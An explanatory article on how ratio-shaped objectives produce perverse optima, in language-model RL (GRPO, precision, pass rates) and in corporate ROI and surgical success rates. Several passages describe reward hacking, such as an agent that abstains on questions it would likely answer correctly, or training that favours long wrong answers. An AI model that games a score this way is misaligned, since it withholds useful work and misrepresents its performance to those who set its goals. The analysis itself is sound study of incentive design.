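# Perverse optima of ratio-shaped rewards and success rates in reinforcement learning

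## How a ratio objective chooses, and when it chooses badly

A ratio objective is a score of the form N/D, where N measures what someone gains and D measures the resources they used or the attempts they made to gain it. Their behaviour affects N and may also affect D. Companies judge their divisions by return on investment, which is profit divided by assets. Researchers grade search engines and language models on precision, the share of the answers given that are correct, and programmers quote a pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes. Ratios are useful for comparing things of different sizes. If one clinic has fifty patients and another has five thousand, comparing their cure rates is more informative than comparing how many people they cured.

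Ratios cause trouble when people use them as targets rather than descriptions. A ratio rises when its numerator grows or its denominator shrinks, and shrinking the denominator is often easier. If a student is scored on the fraction of attempted exam questions she gets right, she can get a perfect score by answering only the one question she is sure of and leaving the rest blank. This behaviour is a perverse optimum, meaning that it maximises the stated score but isn't what the person who wrote the score wanted. Machine learning researchers would call it reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers hoped to encourage.

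Still, some ratios are the right thing to maximise. Whether a given ratio is the right objective depends mostly on how much a unit of its denominator would be worth in its best alternative use.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using its policy, a learned rule that gives either an action or a set of probabilities over actions for each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run of the task, often with later rewards discounted, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace a family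 of training methods for language models back to this objective.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model fits this scheme. The state is the question plus the text the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The run ends when the model emits a stop marker or reaches its token limit. In the paper's mathematics experiments, the reward is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

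Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to adjust the model. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight, and a checker scores each one. To get each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline subtracted from each score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

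A designer can use a ratio as the reward, though nothing here requires it. With that reward, training will favour whatever raises the ratio, including a smaller denominator.

### Ratio of totals, average of ratios

With more than one task, "the ratio" can mean either the ratio of totals or the average of the tasks' ratios. Suppose an agent answers one question on Monday and gets it right, then answers a hundred on Tuesday and gets fifty right. The ratio of totals is 51/101, or about 0.50, while the average of the two daily ratios is 0.75. The ratio of totals weights every answer equally, but the average weights every day equally, so Monday's one answer counts as much as Tuesday's hundred combined. Under the average, an agent that chooses how many questions to attempt each day therefore also chooses how much each answer counts.

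Both versions appear in the formal literature. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) divides a policy's expected reward by its expected cost. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) computes the ratio for each run and then averages across runs, which it lists as one of its differences from earlier work. For a process that runs forever, the choice often makes no difference. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also averages the ratio across runs, but when the policy always settles into one recurring set of states, this average equals long-run average reward divided by long-run average cost. For short, separate tasks, the two versions can differ widely, as in the Monday and Tuesday example.

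GRPO involves the same kind of choice, about how to average over tokens, because each answer has one advantage but the update works token by token. The original version averages within each answer and then across answers. A later variant, DAPO, pools every token in the group and divides once by the total. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that each option has a bias. Under pooling, the relative weight of right and wrong answers depends on their length, so if the wrong answers are twice as long on average, they collectively get twice the weight in the update. Averaging answer by answer removes that imbalance but gives each token in a long answer less influence than a token in a short one.

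Their remedy averages tokens separately among the right answers and the wrong answers, then combines the two averages, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. They call the improvement consistent, but the results are more mixed. With one small model and training set, the remedy finished at 47.0% accuracy, against 44.8% for averaging by answer and 43.6% for pooling. With a larger model on the same data, averaging by answer finished slightly ahead of the remedy, at 34.5% against 34.2%.

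From here on, N/D means the ratio of totals.

### The marginal rule

Take an agent that so far has N in the numerator and D in the denominator, with D positive. It can take on one more item, which would add n to the top and d to the bottom. The ratio rises if

(N + n)/(D + d) > N/D.

Multiply both sides by the two denominators, cancel the term ND that appears on each side, and what remains is nD > Nd, or

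n/d > N/D.

Adding an item raises the ratio only if the item's own ratio is higher than the current one. Similarly, a mark below a student's average lowers that average, even if the mark is good.

Whether the item is worth having is a separate matter. Let c be the price of the denominator, meaning what one unit of D is worth in its best other use, measured in units of N. For a company c would be the cost of capital. Taking the item gains n and uses up resources worth cd, so the agent should take it when n exceeds cd, that is, when

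n/d > c.

An agent follows this second rule if its score is a difference objective, N − cD, with c set from outside.

The two rules compare the same quantity, n/d, with different thresholds, so they disagree about every item that falls between the thresholds. If c is 0.5, the numerator is correct answers and the denominator is attempts, then a question that an agent has an 80% chance of answering correctly is well worth attempting. But if the agent already expects nine correct answers from ten attempts, trying the question would lower its expected precision from 0.90 to 9.8/11, or 0.89, so an agent that maximises precision declines. An agent that expects only two correct answers from ten will attempt a question with a 40% chance, even though 0.4 is below c, because doing so raises its expected precision from 0.20 to 2.4/11, or 0.22.

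When N/D is above c, the agent refuses good items, and when N/D is below c, it accepts bad ones. Accountants know the same two errors from return on investment. The problem in both seems to be that the cutoff depends on the agent's record. Two equally able agents facing the same question will decide differently because their records differ, and the one with the better record will turn away more good work.

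The rule also implies that an agent with a negative numerator can improve its score through waste. An item with n = 0 is pure padding, since it gains nothing and uses up d. Adding it raises the ratio if 0 > N/D, which happens when N is negative, because the same loss is then spread over more units.

Liu and colleagues found roughly this fault in GRPO. The algorithm divides each answer's contribution to the update, rather than its reward, by the answer's length, which the model controls. Training therefore favours short right answers, whose tokens are each reinforced more strongly, and long wrong answers, whose tokens are each penalised less. Liu and colleagues replaced the length with a constant, also removed the division by the standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with both versions. Under GRPO, responses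 kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO contained this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the length divisor. The direction of its bias follows from the algebra, but the size is disputed. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers run longer than right ones under averaging by answer, though harder questions might produce that pattern on their own. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single GRPO step, so the effect on training is fairly small. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with whole sequences.

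### Ten questions

A small example shows how much the two objectives can differ. An agent faces ten questions and knows its chance of answering each correctly: .99, .95, .9, .8, .7, .6, .5, .4, .3 and .2. It may abstain on as many as it likes. It should start with the questions it is surest of, so it only has to decide how many to answer.

| Questions answered | Chance on the last one | Expected correct | Precision | Expected score at +1, −1, 0 |
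|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .99 | 0.99 | .990 | 0.98 |
| 2 | .95 | 1.94 | .970 | 1.88 |
| 3 | .90 | 2.84 | .947 | 2.68 |
| 4 | .80 | 3.64 | .910 | 3.28 |
| 5 | .70 | 4.34 | .868 | 3.68 |
| 6 | .60 | 4.94 | .823 | 3.88 |
| 7 | .50 | 5.44 | .777 | 3.88 |
| 8 | .40 | 5.84 | .730 | 3.68 |
| 9 | .30 | 6.14 | .682 | 3.28 |
| 10 | .20 | 6.34 | .634 | 2.68 |

Precision is highest, at .99, when the agent answers the first question and stops. Its coverage, the share of questions it attempts, is then one in ten. After the first answer, the marginal rule sets the threshold for answering another question at .99. No remaining question reaches it, so the agent skips all of them, including one it would get right 95 times in 100.

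The last column gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. The total is N − (D − N) = 2(N − D/2), which is a difference objective with c = 0.5, apart from the factor of two. It is highest when the agent answers every question it has a better than even chance of getting right. There are six of these, and answering them gives a precision of about .82. The seventh question is a coin flip, so answering it doesn't change the expected score. The agent that maximises precision scores 0.98 points, and the one that answers six questions scores 3.88.

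Setting the penalty at minus one is a judgement, and a harsher penalty would justify more caution. But the agent would be right to skip the .95 question only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 19 times the reward for a right one. That may be true in some settings, such as medicine, but someone who picks precision as a training target has probably not decided that theirs is one of them.

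A hard exam produces the opposite error. If only the last three questions remain, with chances of .4, .3 and .2, the agent maximizes precision by attempting just the first of them, which it will probably get wrong, although leaving the paper blank would be best under the points scheme.

### The price hidden inside a ratio

In 1966 R. Jagannathan published a theorem about ratios of this kind that makes the comparison between N/D and c exact. Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, gave a simpler proof and built an algorithm on the theorem. Fractional programming is the branch of optimisation that deals with ratios.

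Let r be the highest value of N/D that any available policy attains, and suppose D is positive for every policy. Then a policy maximises N/D if and only if it maximises N − rD.

Every policy has N/D ≤ r, because r is the maximum ratio. Since D is positive, multiplying by D and rearranging gives N − rD ≤ 0, with equality exactly when N/D = r. Some policy attains r, so the maximum of N − rD is zero, and the policies that reach it are exactly those with N/D = r.

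Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976) state the result in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* and credit it to both men. In *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) extend it to denominators that are always negative, where the maximisation becomes a minimisation. They also apply it to the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure of return per unit of risk.

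An agent that maximises N/D behaves as if it were maximising the difference N − rD, where r is the best achievable ratio. Nobody chooses the penalty r; it depends on which policies are available. Ma and colleagues describe the best ratio as "an endogenous product rather than an exogenous input". The penalty is also high, because at r the best policy has a difference of zero, and any larger penalty would make the difference negative for every policy. In the ten-question example, the agent acts as if each attempt carried a penalty of .99 of a correct answer.

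Since r is unknown at the outset, finding it takes some work. Dinkelbach's iteration does it by trial prices:

1. Start with any trial price t, for instance zero.
2. Find the policy that maximises N − tD.
3. If the maximum is zero, stop: t is the best ratio and the policy attains it. Otherwise set t to that policy's own ratio N/D and go back to step 2.

Each pass that starts with t below r raises t. The best policy then has N − tD = (r − t)D, which is positive, so the maximum in step 2 is also positive and the policy found there has N/D above t. If t starts above r, one pass brings it down to r or below, because the new t is a ratio that some policy attains.

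On the ten questions, the iteration starts with a threshold of zero, so the agent answers everything, with precision .634. At a threshold of .634 it answers only the five questions with better chances than that, and precision rises to .868. At .868 it answers three (.947), at .947 it answers two (.970), and at .970 it answers one (.990). At .990 the maximum is zero and the procedure stops. Each pass solves a problem that someone could reasonably have, and the second, with five answers, is close to what the points scheme recommends. But each improvement in the ratio raises the threshold, so the agent answers fewer questions, which improves the ratio again.

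The iteration is a very good computing method. Schaible (1976), in *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm*, showed that it converges superlinearly, meaning that each pass shrinks the error by a larger factor than the last. Sun and Schwarzkopf (2026), in *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control*, prove that it ends after finitely many passes when there are finitely many options. They used it to set stock levels for up to 91,155 products at once in three or four passes. Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, study the problem of choosing a subset of items to optimise a ratio of two totals, of which the ten questions are a tiny case.

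Reinforcement learning researchers have a reason of their own to like it. Standard methods depend on rewards that add up from step to step, and a ratio of two sums does not add up that way. For a fixed t, however, N − tD is an ordinary return in which each unit of D carries a fee, and provided N and D themselves add up over steps, any standard method can handle it. Uribe Muriel and colleagues build their algorithm on this: they fix the rate, solve the resulting task with whatever method is to hand, and only then update the rate. (The Sharpe ratio needs extra machinery, because variance does not add up over steps either.)

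### When the hidden price is the right one

By the theorem, an agent that maximises N/D acts as if each unit of D it uses subtracts r from N. A ratio is therefore the correct objective if the agent can earn r elsewhere with each unit of D it saves.

Uribe Muriel and colleagues give an example in which a player wins a dollar for each game won and loses a dollar for each game lost. A cautious policy always wins but takes 100 moves. A fast policy wins with probability 0.6 and takes 10 moves on average, so its expected payout is 20 cents a game. The cautious policy is better for a single game because it earns a dollar instead of an expected 20 cents. Over a long day of playing, the fast policy is better because it earns 2 cents a move, while the cautious one earns 1 cent. Reward per move is the right objective for that day because each move saved can be used in the next game, where it earns the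 rate r, which is 2 cents.

In intermediate cases, too, the better policy depends on how much a move is worth in some other use. If a move is worth c cents elsewhere, the cautious policy is worth 100 − 100c cents a game and the fast one 20 − 10c, so the two are equal when c is about 0.9. When c is lower, the player should take the sure win, even though the fast policy has the higher ratio.

The exam is different because an attempt saved on the .95 question can't be used on another .99 question, as the paper has only one. With the same chances of success, precision would be a sensible objective if the agent had an endless supply of questions in the same mix and a strict limit on how many it could answer. The best policy would then be to wait for the .99 questions, because skipping any other question would save an attempt for one of them.

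Chen and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that should collect trash while conserving energy. Suppose its score is trash collected per unit of energy. If the building always holds more trash than the robot can collect on its battery, it can use the energy saved by skipping a distant corner to collect nearer trash at about the same rate, and the ratio is a good guide. If the building is small and the robot recharges easily overnight, the saved energy has almost no other use. The robot should then clean the distant corner too, but maximising the ratio keeps it near the charger. Chen and colleagues warn that a system may maximise its efficiency "by doing useless things". They therefore require the agent to keep returning to certain target states, regardless of the effect on the ratio.

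Sun and Schwarzkopf impose a similar requirement in their work on stock control. They maximise the ratio of gross margin to the money invested in inventory, subject to a minimum share of time in stock. As they raised that minimum, the best attainable ratio fell, gently at first and then steeply. They treat the drop as the economic cost of better service. That interpretation holds if the money freed by holding less stock can earn the same return elsewhere in the business. If it would sit in a bank account instead, part of the measured cost is an artefact of using a ratio as the objective.

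If the agent cannot affect D, maximising N/D is the same as maximising N, so the ratio creates no trade-off between the two. For example, a pass rate over a fixed list of tests that the agent can't skip or rewrite is harmless in this respect. A designer should therefore check whether the agent can affect the denominator before worrying about how the ratio trades it against the numerator.

### Nothing divided by nothing

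An agent that abstains on every question has zero right answers out of zero attempts, and 0/0 is undefined. The theorem excludes this case by assuming a positive denominator. In training, though, some policy will eventually attempt nothing, and the program will have to record a number for it. The choice of that number can determine what the agent learns.

If the designer sets 0/0 to 1, on the grounds that an agent that answers nothing makes no mistakes, then answering nothing scores higher than every other policy in the ten-question example, including the one with .99 precision. If 0/0 is set to 0, any attempt with some chance of success scores higher than answering nothing, so on the hard exam the agent again makes a bet it will probably lose. In general, if 0/0 is set to v, the agent attempts something only if its best attainable ratio is above v. Setting v to 0.5 therefore fixes the problem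 on the hard exam but not on the ordinary one, where the agent's first answer already exceeds the threshold and the agent still stops there. Excluding blank papers from the average also creates a bad incentive, since an agent that sits many exams could then hand in only the papers where it is almost certain of its best answer.

Published work handles a vanishing denominator in different ways. Chen and colleagues require every action to have a positive cost. In Ma and colleagues' work, the denominator of the Sharpe ratio vanishes when a policy has no risk, so they give such policies a very large artificial variance to ensure that the optimiser never selects them. Von Essen and Jobstmann add 1 to the denominator, which has no effect over an endless run in which costs keep accumulating. But their ratio divides bad events by good ones, and lower is better, so a run in which both eventually stop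 gets a perfect score of 0/(1 + 0). Only the environment, or the separate logical specification that the system must satisfy, can rule out such a run.

On a short task, the 1 added to the denominator to prevent division by zero also changes how many questions the agent should answer. With N/(D + 1) as the score, the ten-question agent gets .495 for answering one question, .728 for answering four and .576 for answering all ten, which moves the optimum from one question to four. The extra unit acts like one compulsory wrong answer. It lowers the starting ratio, so the agent can raise its score by adding questions it is less likely to get right. The difference objective needs no such convention, since the score for answering nothing is 0 − c × 0 = 0.

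GRPO's other divisor, the standard deviation of a group's scores, can produce 0/0. When every answer in a group gets the same score, both the standard deviation and each answer's distance from the average are zero. Huang and colleagues define the standard deviation with a small constant under the square root, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A small but nonzero standard deviation causes more trouble, because dividing by it produces large advantages. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is almost 3.9, against 1 when half are right. Liu and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With rewards on a continuous scale, the standard deviation can be smaller still, so *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state how confident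 they are, subtracts the group's average and leaves out the division.

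## Return on investment as a measure of company divisions

Large companies usually split into divisions, and head office has to judge the division managers even though they know their businesses better than it does. Profit alone is a poor measure because it leaves out most of the cost of the money tied up in factories, stock and equipment. A manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to accept any project that earns more than the interest on the loan that funds it. O'Byrne (2019), in *Why EVA Bonus Plans Failed*, describes how companies can keep earnings per share growing by putting ever more capital into projects that return more than the after-tax cost of debt but much less than the cost of capital.

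The cost of capital is the return that a company's lenders and shareholders require for leaving their money in it. Companies usually estimate it as an average of the returns the two groups require, weighted by how much of the money each provides. If half the money comes from lenders who require 5% and half from shareholders who require 15%, the cost of capital is 10%.

Accountants have two standard ways to account for capital when measuring a division's performance. Return on investment (ROI) is the ratio of the division's profit to its assets. Residual income is a difference objective, the division's profit minus a charge equal to the value of its assets times the cost of capital. *Divisional performance management*, an ACCA study guide for trainee accountants, adds that when judging the manager rather than the division, head office should count only the profit and assets the manager controls.

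### One division, worked through

A division that earns a profit of 20 on assets of 100, in a company whose cost of capital is 10%, has an ROI of 20% and a residual income of 20 − 10 = 10. The table shows how both measures change when the manager adds a project or sells an asset, first for this division and then for a weaker one that earns only 6 on assets of 100.

| | Profit | Assets | ROI | Residual income |
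|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong division now | 20 | 100 | 20% | 10 |
| It adds a project earning 7.5 on 50 | 27.5 | 150 | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| It instead sells an asset of 40 that earns 6 | 14 | 60 | 23.3% | 8 |
| Weak division now | 6 | 100 | 6% | −4 |
| It adds a project earning 4 on 50 | 10 | 150 | 6.7% | −5 |

The strong division's project returns 15%. It earns 7.5 a year on capital that costs the company 5, so the company gains 2.5. But 15% is less than the 20% the division already earns, so by the marginal rule the project lowers the division's ROI, and a manager who wants a high ROI turns the project down.

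Selling the asset, which also earns 15%, is the same mistake in reverse. When the manager sends the 40 from the sale to head office, the company saves 4 a year in capital costs but loses 6 in profit, while ROI rises by more than three points. This case may be more worrying in practice because the accounts show the sale as an improvement, whereas head office may never hear about a project that a manager quietly dropped.

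In the weak division, a project that returns 8% raises ROI even though it earns 4 a year on capital that costs the company 5. So one manager refuses a project that returns 15% while another accepts one that returns 8%. If head office moved that 50 of capital from the weak division's project to the strong division's, the company would earn 3.5 more a year.

Residual income gives the right answer in all three decisions because every manager faces the same 10% threshold, whatever their division earned last year.

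### Jensen and Murphy's rule, and its exception

Jensen and Murphy (2004) generalise this argument in *Remuneration*, a long report on executive pay. In recommendation R-28, they tell companies not to measure performance with ratios anywhere in the organisation: "If it is a performance measure and a ratio, it's wrong." Their reason, illustrated in the table, is that a manager whose bonus depends on returns has an incentive to pursue only the project with the highest return and ignore profitable ones that earn slightly less.

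They argue for the rule but do not test it. Just before stating it, they list three companies whose bonus schemes backfired, but none of the schemes used a ratio. Heinz gave division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments to ensure an increase. Dun & Bradstreet gave its salespeople a bonus only when a customer bought a larger subscription, and Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs. These are good examples of people gaming a measure, and they suggest that avoiding ratios is not enough to prevent it.

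Jensen and Murphy also allow an exception to the rule, writing that return on assets can work if the manager may decide which assets to use but not how many. Suppose head office gives a manager 100 of capital and requires the manager to use all of it. Because the denominator is fixed, the plan with the highest ROI also has the highest profit and residual income.

They say companies almost never arrange things this way. It also leaves head office with the harder question of how much capital each division should get, and head office depends on the managers for much of what it knows about that. A manager with a 20% ROI still has a reason to be unenthusiastic about a 15% project when head office asks. (Fixing the denominator is a general remedy, and it has similar costs elsewhere.)

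One bonus plan they praise, Disney's, was close to residual income. It paid the chief executive 2% of income above a threshold of about 11% of the book value of the company's net assets. Jensen has also accepted that using two measures together can partly limit manipulation of either one. He told *CFO* magazine that if a company uses both sales growth and return on assets, a manager who sells valuable assets to raise the return will lower sales. He added that head office must then tell the manager how to weight the two measures in a single score.

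### Earnings per share and return on equity

The same problem can arise for a whole company. In 2011 the UK government commissioned the economist John Kay to review how equity markets affect British businesses. In his final report, published in July 2012, Kay warned that managers can raise earnings per share or return on equity by "reducing the denominator rather than by increasing the numerator", even if the underlying value of the business stays the same or falls. Wim Van der Stede, an accounting professor at LSE, quotes this warning.

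The obvious way to raise earnings per share is a buyback, in which a company purchases its own shares and cancels them. Suppose a company earns 100 and has 100 shares, each worth 20. It buys ten shares with 200 of spare cash that was earning 2% after tax. Profit falls to 96, but only 90 shares remain, so earnings per share rise from 1.00 to about 1.07. A chief executive with a target of 1.05 has now met it, although the remaining shareholders are no richer if the company paid a fair price.

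London Business School describes a study of whether executives do this in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London. Over ten years, the researchers found no firm that beat its earnings-per-share target but would have missed it without buybacks. Firms that beat their targets had bought back fewer shares than firms that missed. Executives with such targets did not buy back more shares than executives without them. The UK government's *Executive Pay and Investment in the UK* reports the same result and adds that the study found no evidence of buybacks crowding out investment.

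This is fairly strong evidence against a popular complaint, but according to a later summary from London Business School, the buybacks were too small to affect performance meaningfully. The finding therefore doesn't show what managers would do with a denominator they could change more easily, such as a division's assets. The same researchers also found 28 cases in which a chief executive reached a bonus threshold by cutting investment, and 46 in which a chief executive increased investment and just missed the level that pays the maximum bonus. This is some evidence that targets change behaviour, but not that executives always sacrifice investment to get the largest payout.

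Banks can change the denominator more easily. Return on equity is profit divided by the shareholders' stake, and a bank can shrink that stake by borrowing more. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 that earn 5%, and it borrows at 4%. With equity of 100, it pays 36 in interest and keeps 14, a return on equity of 14%. With equity of 50, it pays 38 and keeps 12, a return of 24%. Profit is lower, and the bank would no longer survive a 6% loss on its assets. Many bankers raised the return sometimes "and kept the E low at all times", according to a speech published by the Bank of England.

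Residual income wouldn't fix this by itself. If shareholders charge 10% for their equity in both cases, the bank's residual income rises from 4 to 7 as it borrows more. The charge has to rise with the risk, since shareholders should demand a higher return when the bank borrows more. The problem seems to come as much from leaving out risk as from using a ratio.

### Christensen on innovation

Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, thought ratios like ROI were one reason established companies struggle to create new products. In *Clay Christensen*, an interview with Kirsner (2014), he singled out internal rate of return and return on net assets, which is closely related to ROI. A company can raise its return on net assets by making more profit, which takes innovation, or by outsourcing work and getting assets off its books, which he said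 is "a lot easier".

His complaint about the internal rate of return differs slightly because it concerns time. A project's internal rate of return is the discount rate at which the present value of its future payments equals its cost. Suppose one project costs 100 and pays 120 after a year, while another costs 100 and pays 200 after five years. Their internal rates of return are 20% and about 15%, so a company that ranks projects by this measure prefers the first. But at a cost of capital of 10%, the first project adds 9 to the company's value today and the second adds 24.

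The quick project would be the better choice if the company could repeat it. Reinvesting everything at 20% a year turns 100 into 249 after five years, compared with 200 from the slow project. But a mature business may not have a new 20% project every year.

Christensen made that connection himself in a 2012 *New York Times* article, which *National Review* quotes. He wrote that the doctrine of using capital efficiently made sense "when capital was scarce" but becomes the wrong rule when capital is abundant. In the terms used here, abundant capital means a low c. If the cost of capital falls from 10% to 4%, the strong division's 15% project adds 5.5 a year in value instead of 2.5, so under residual income the manager has more reason to take it. Under ROI the manager still rejects the project, because it would lower the division's 20% return.

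Christensen explains well how the incentive could hold back innovation, but does not measure how often it does. Slow projects are also at a disadvantage under any measure that head office checks once a year, including residual income.

### What happened when companies switched

The best direct evidence on ROI and investment comes from companies that changed their bonus plans. Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, tested an argument that he traces to a 1965 textbook by David Solomons. According to this argument, managers invest too much when their bonuses depend on earnings, because they accept any project that returns more than the cost of debt, and too little when their bonuses depend on ROI. Switching to residual income should therefore lower investment in companies that previously used earnings and raise it in companies that previously used ROI.

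Earlier studies had treated all adopters as if they came from earnings, and their results conflicted. Balachandran read company filings and identified 181 firms that adopted residual income for executive pay between 1986 and 1998. He had financial data for 147 of them. Of these, 56 had previously used ROI and 67 had used earnings, and he could not tell for the other 24. (He counted firms that had used both as ROI firms, which should make any effect harder to find.)

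He measured investment net of disposals, as a share of assets at the start of the year. For each firm, he compared the change in investment in the first year of residual income with the change two years earlier, under the old plan. He found no effect when he pooled the two groups, but when he separated them, investment on this measure fell by 3.2 percentage points of assets for firms that had switched from earnings and rose by 3.0 points for firms that had switched from ROI. The gap of 6.2 points is large, given that these firms invested about 9% or 10% of their assets in an average year. It stayed between 5.3 and 6.2 points across five versions of the test.

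The results within each group are weaker. With no control variables, only the fall among the earnings firms was statistically significant. With one set of controls, only the rise among the ROI firms was significant, and with a fuller set neither change was. The evidence that the two groups diverged is therefore stronger than the evidence that the ROI firms began to invest more, which is the claim that bears on whether ROI had been limiting their investment.

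The averages may also depend heavily on a few firms. Balachandran matched each company with a similar one that had not adopted residual income, but he concedes that the matches were rough. For example, Caterpillar, which makes earth-moving equipment, was paired with the computer maker Compaq. Measured against these controls, the groups differed by 5.4 points in the mean but only 1.8 points in the median.

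He found no change in research spending, which supports his interpretation. Standard accounting deducts this spending from profit immediately, so it lowers all three measures, and switching between them should not affect it much.

The larger difficulty is that the companies chose to switch. Balachandran points out that a factor common to both groups would cancel out of the comparison, and that no existing theory suggests a factor that would differ between them. But the groups may already have had different investment plans. A company about to expand has a reason to drop ROI, because the expansion would lower it, and a company that wants to limit spending has a reason to drop earnings. These motives would produce the pattern he found even if the new bonus plans had no effect on investment. He accepts that the data cannot separate "you get what you pay for" from "you pay for what you expect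 to get", and he does not test whether the new level of investment was better for the companies.

### An experiment on risk

Brown, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Performance Measures on Risk in Capital Investment Decisions*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning participants to see project outcomes as either ROI or residual income. They recruited 100 people online to act as division managers and make five choices, each between two projects with the same expected income but different amounts of risk. Every project cost $700, and a given outcome earned the same bonus whichever measure a participant saw.

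Participants who saw ROI chose the riskier project 53% of the time, compared with 45% for those who saw residual income (p = 0.07). Most of the difference came from people who described themselves as cautious, who chose the riskier project 48% of the time under ROI and 37% under residual income. Among the less cautious, the figures were 55% and 52%. *How Return on Investment and Residual Income Performance Measures and Risk Preferences*, a later version published in *Management Science* in 2023, reports the same pattern in its abstract.

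Their explanation is that people dislike negative numbers. If a $700 project earns $50 and the required return is 10%, its ROI of 7.1% looks like a modest success, but its residual income of −$20 looks like a loss. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a loss will find more projects acceptable under ROI than under residual income.

Brown and colleagues suggest that this extra willingness to take risks may partly offset ROI's tendency to discourage investment, and may help explain why companies keep using it. That is possible, but the experiment cannot show it. Every project cost $700, so participants could not change the denominator, and both measures ranked all outcomes identically. The experiment tested how people perceive the measures, but not the incentive to refuse a project or sell an asset. The effect was also only marginally significant, and the participants were online workers playing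 for a few dollars.

### The case for ROI, and the trouble with residual income

Unlike profit, ROI takes capital into account, and it lets head office compare units of different sizes. Van der Stede's commentary discusses a study which found that managers took a longer view when their bonus plans included accounting returns, an association even stronger than the one for non-financial measures. He finds this plausible up to a point, because a manager who has to think about returns will at least notice the cost of capital. But he worries that a ratio also gives managers "both a numerator and denominator to play with". He recommends measures such as residual income as a partial remedy, but expects the difficulty of the targets and how much say managers have over investment to matter more.

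Residual income makes divisions harder to compare because it depends on their size. A division that earns 120 on assets of 1,000 has an ROI of 12% and a residual income of 20. The strong division from the table has an ROI of 20% but a residual income of only 10. The large division adds more value for the company, but that is weak evidence that its manager is doing the better job. Balachandran notes that bonus plans typically pay for improvements in residual income rather than its level, which removes some of the advantage of starting large.

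Someone also has to choose the cost of capital, and a mistake changes decisions. ACCA warns that companies often charge divisions only for the debt part of their capital. If head office charged 5% instead of 10%, the weak division's 8% project would appear to add 1.5 a year when it actually loses 1. But head office can also charge a riskier division more, which ACCA counts as an advantage of residual income.

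Residual income can also encourage short-term decisions as much as ROI does. If the accounts show no profit until the money arrives, the earlier project that costs 100 and pays 200 after five years has a residual income of −10 in each of the first four years and 90 in the fifth. Discounted at 10%, those figures add up to 24, exactly the value the project adds today. Residual income therefore measures the project's value correctly over its whole life, but a manager who expects to change jobs after three years sees only a loss of 30.

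ROI and residual income both make old equipment look better than it is, because depreciation lowers its book value. Suppose a machine costs 100, loses 10 of book value a year and earns a steady profit of 12 after depreciation. Measured on book value at the start of the year, its ROI is 12% in the first year and 24% in the sixth. With a 10% capital charge, its residual income rises from 2 to 7 over the same period. The machine hasn't improved, but a manager who replaced it would lose the higher figures.

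The consulting firm Stern Stewart designed economic value added (EVA), a trademarked form of residual income, to deal with some of these problems. EVA adjusts the accounts before subtracting the capital charge. It treats spending on research, marketing and training as an investment written off over several years, and it values assets at replacement cost instead of depreciated value.

In an ACCA example, a division spends $50 million on machinery and $14 million on marketing to launch a product halfway through the year. Its ROI drops from 18.7% to 13.7% and its residual income from $20 million to $10.5 million, though the product has had little time to sell. If the accountants spread the marketing cost over five years, residual income is about $20.6 million, slightly more than the year before. If they spread it over two, it is $16.8 million. The choice depends on how long the campaign is expected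 to keep bringing in customers, and the person who knows most about that is usually the manager whose bonus is at stake.

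## Success rates when the one being measured picks the cases

A surgeon judged on her patients' survival can improve her record by refusing high-risk patients. Similarly, a manager judged on return on investment can refuse profitable projects that would lower the average return. This is task avoidance, which means declining, dropping or steering away from tasks that would lower a success rate. Economists have measured it in heart surgery and job training.

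By the marginal rule, a surgeon whose patients survive 97% of the time lowers her rate whenever she operates on someone with a worse chance. She should operate on a patient who has a 90% chance of surviving with the operation and a 70% chance without it, but doing so lowers her rate. Operating on a patient with a 99% chance either way raises her rate without improving the patient's chances, because the rate counts all survivors, including those who would have lived without surgery.

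### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both kinds in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compares trends in these two states with trends in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

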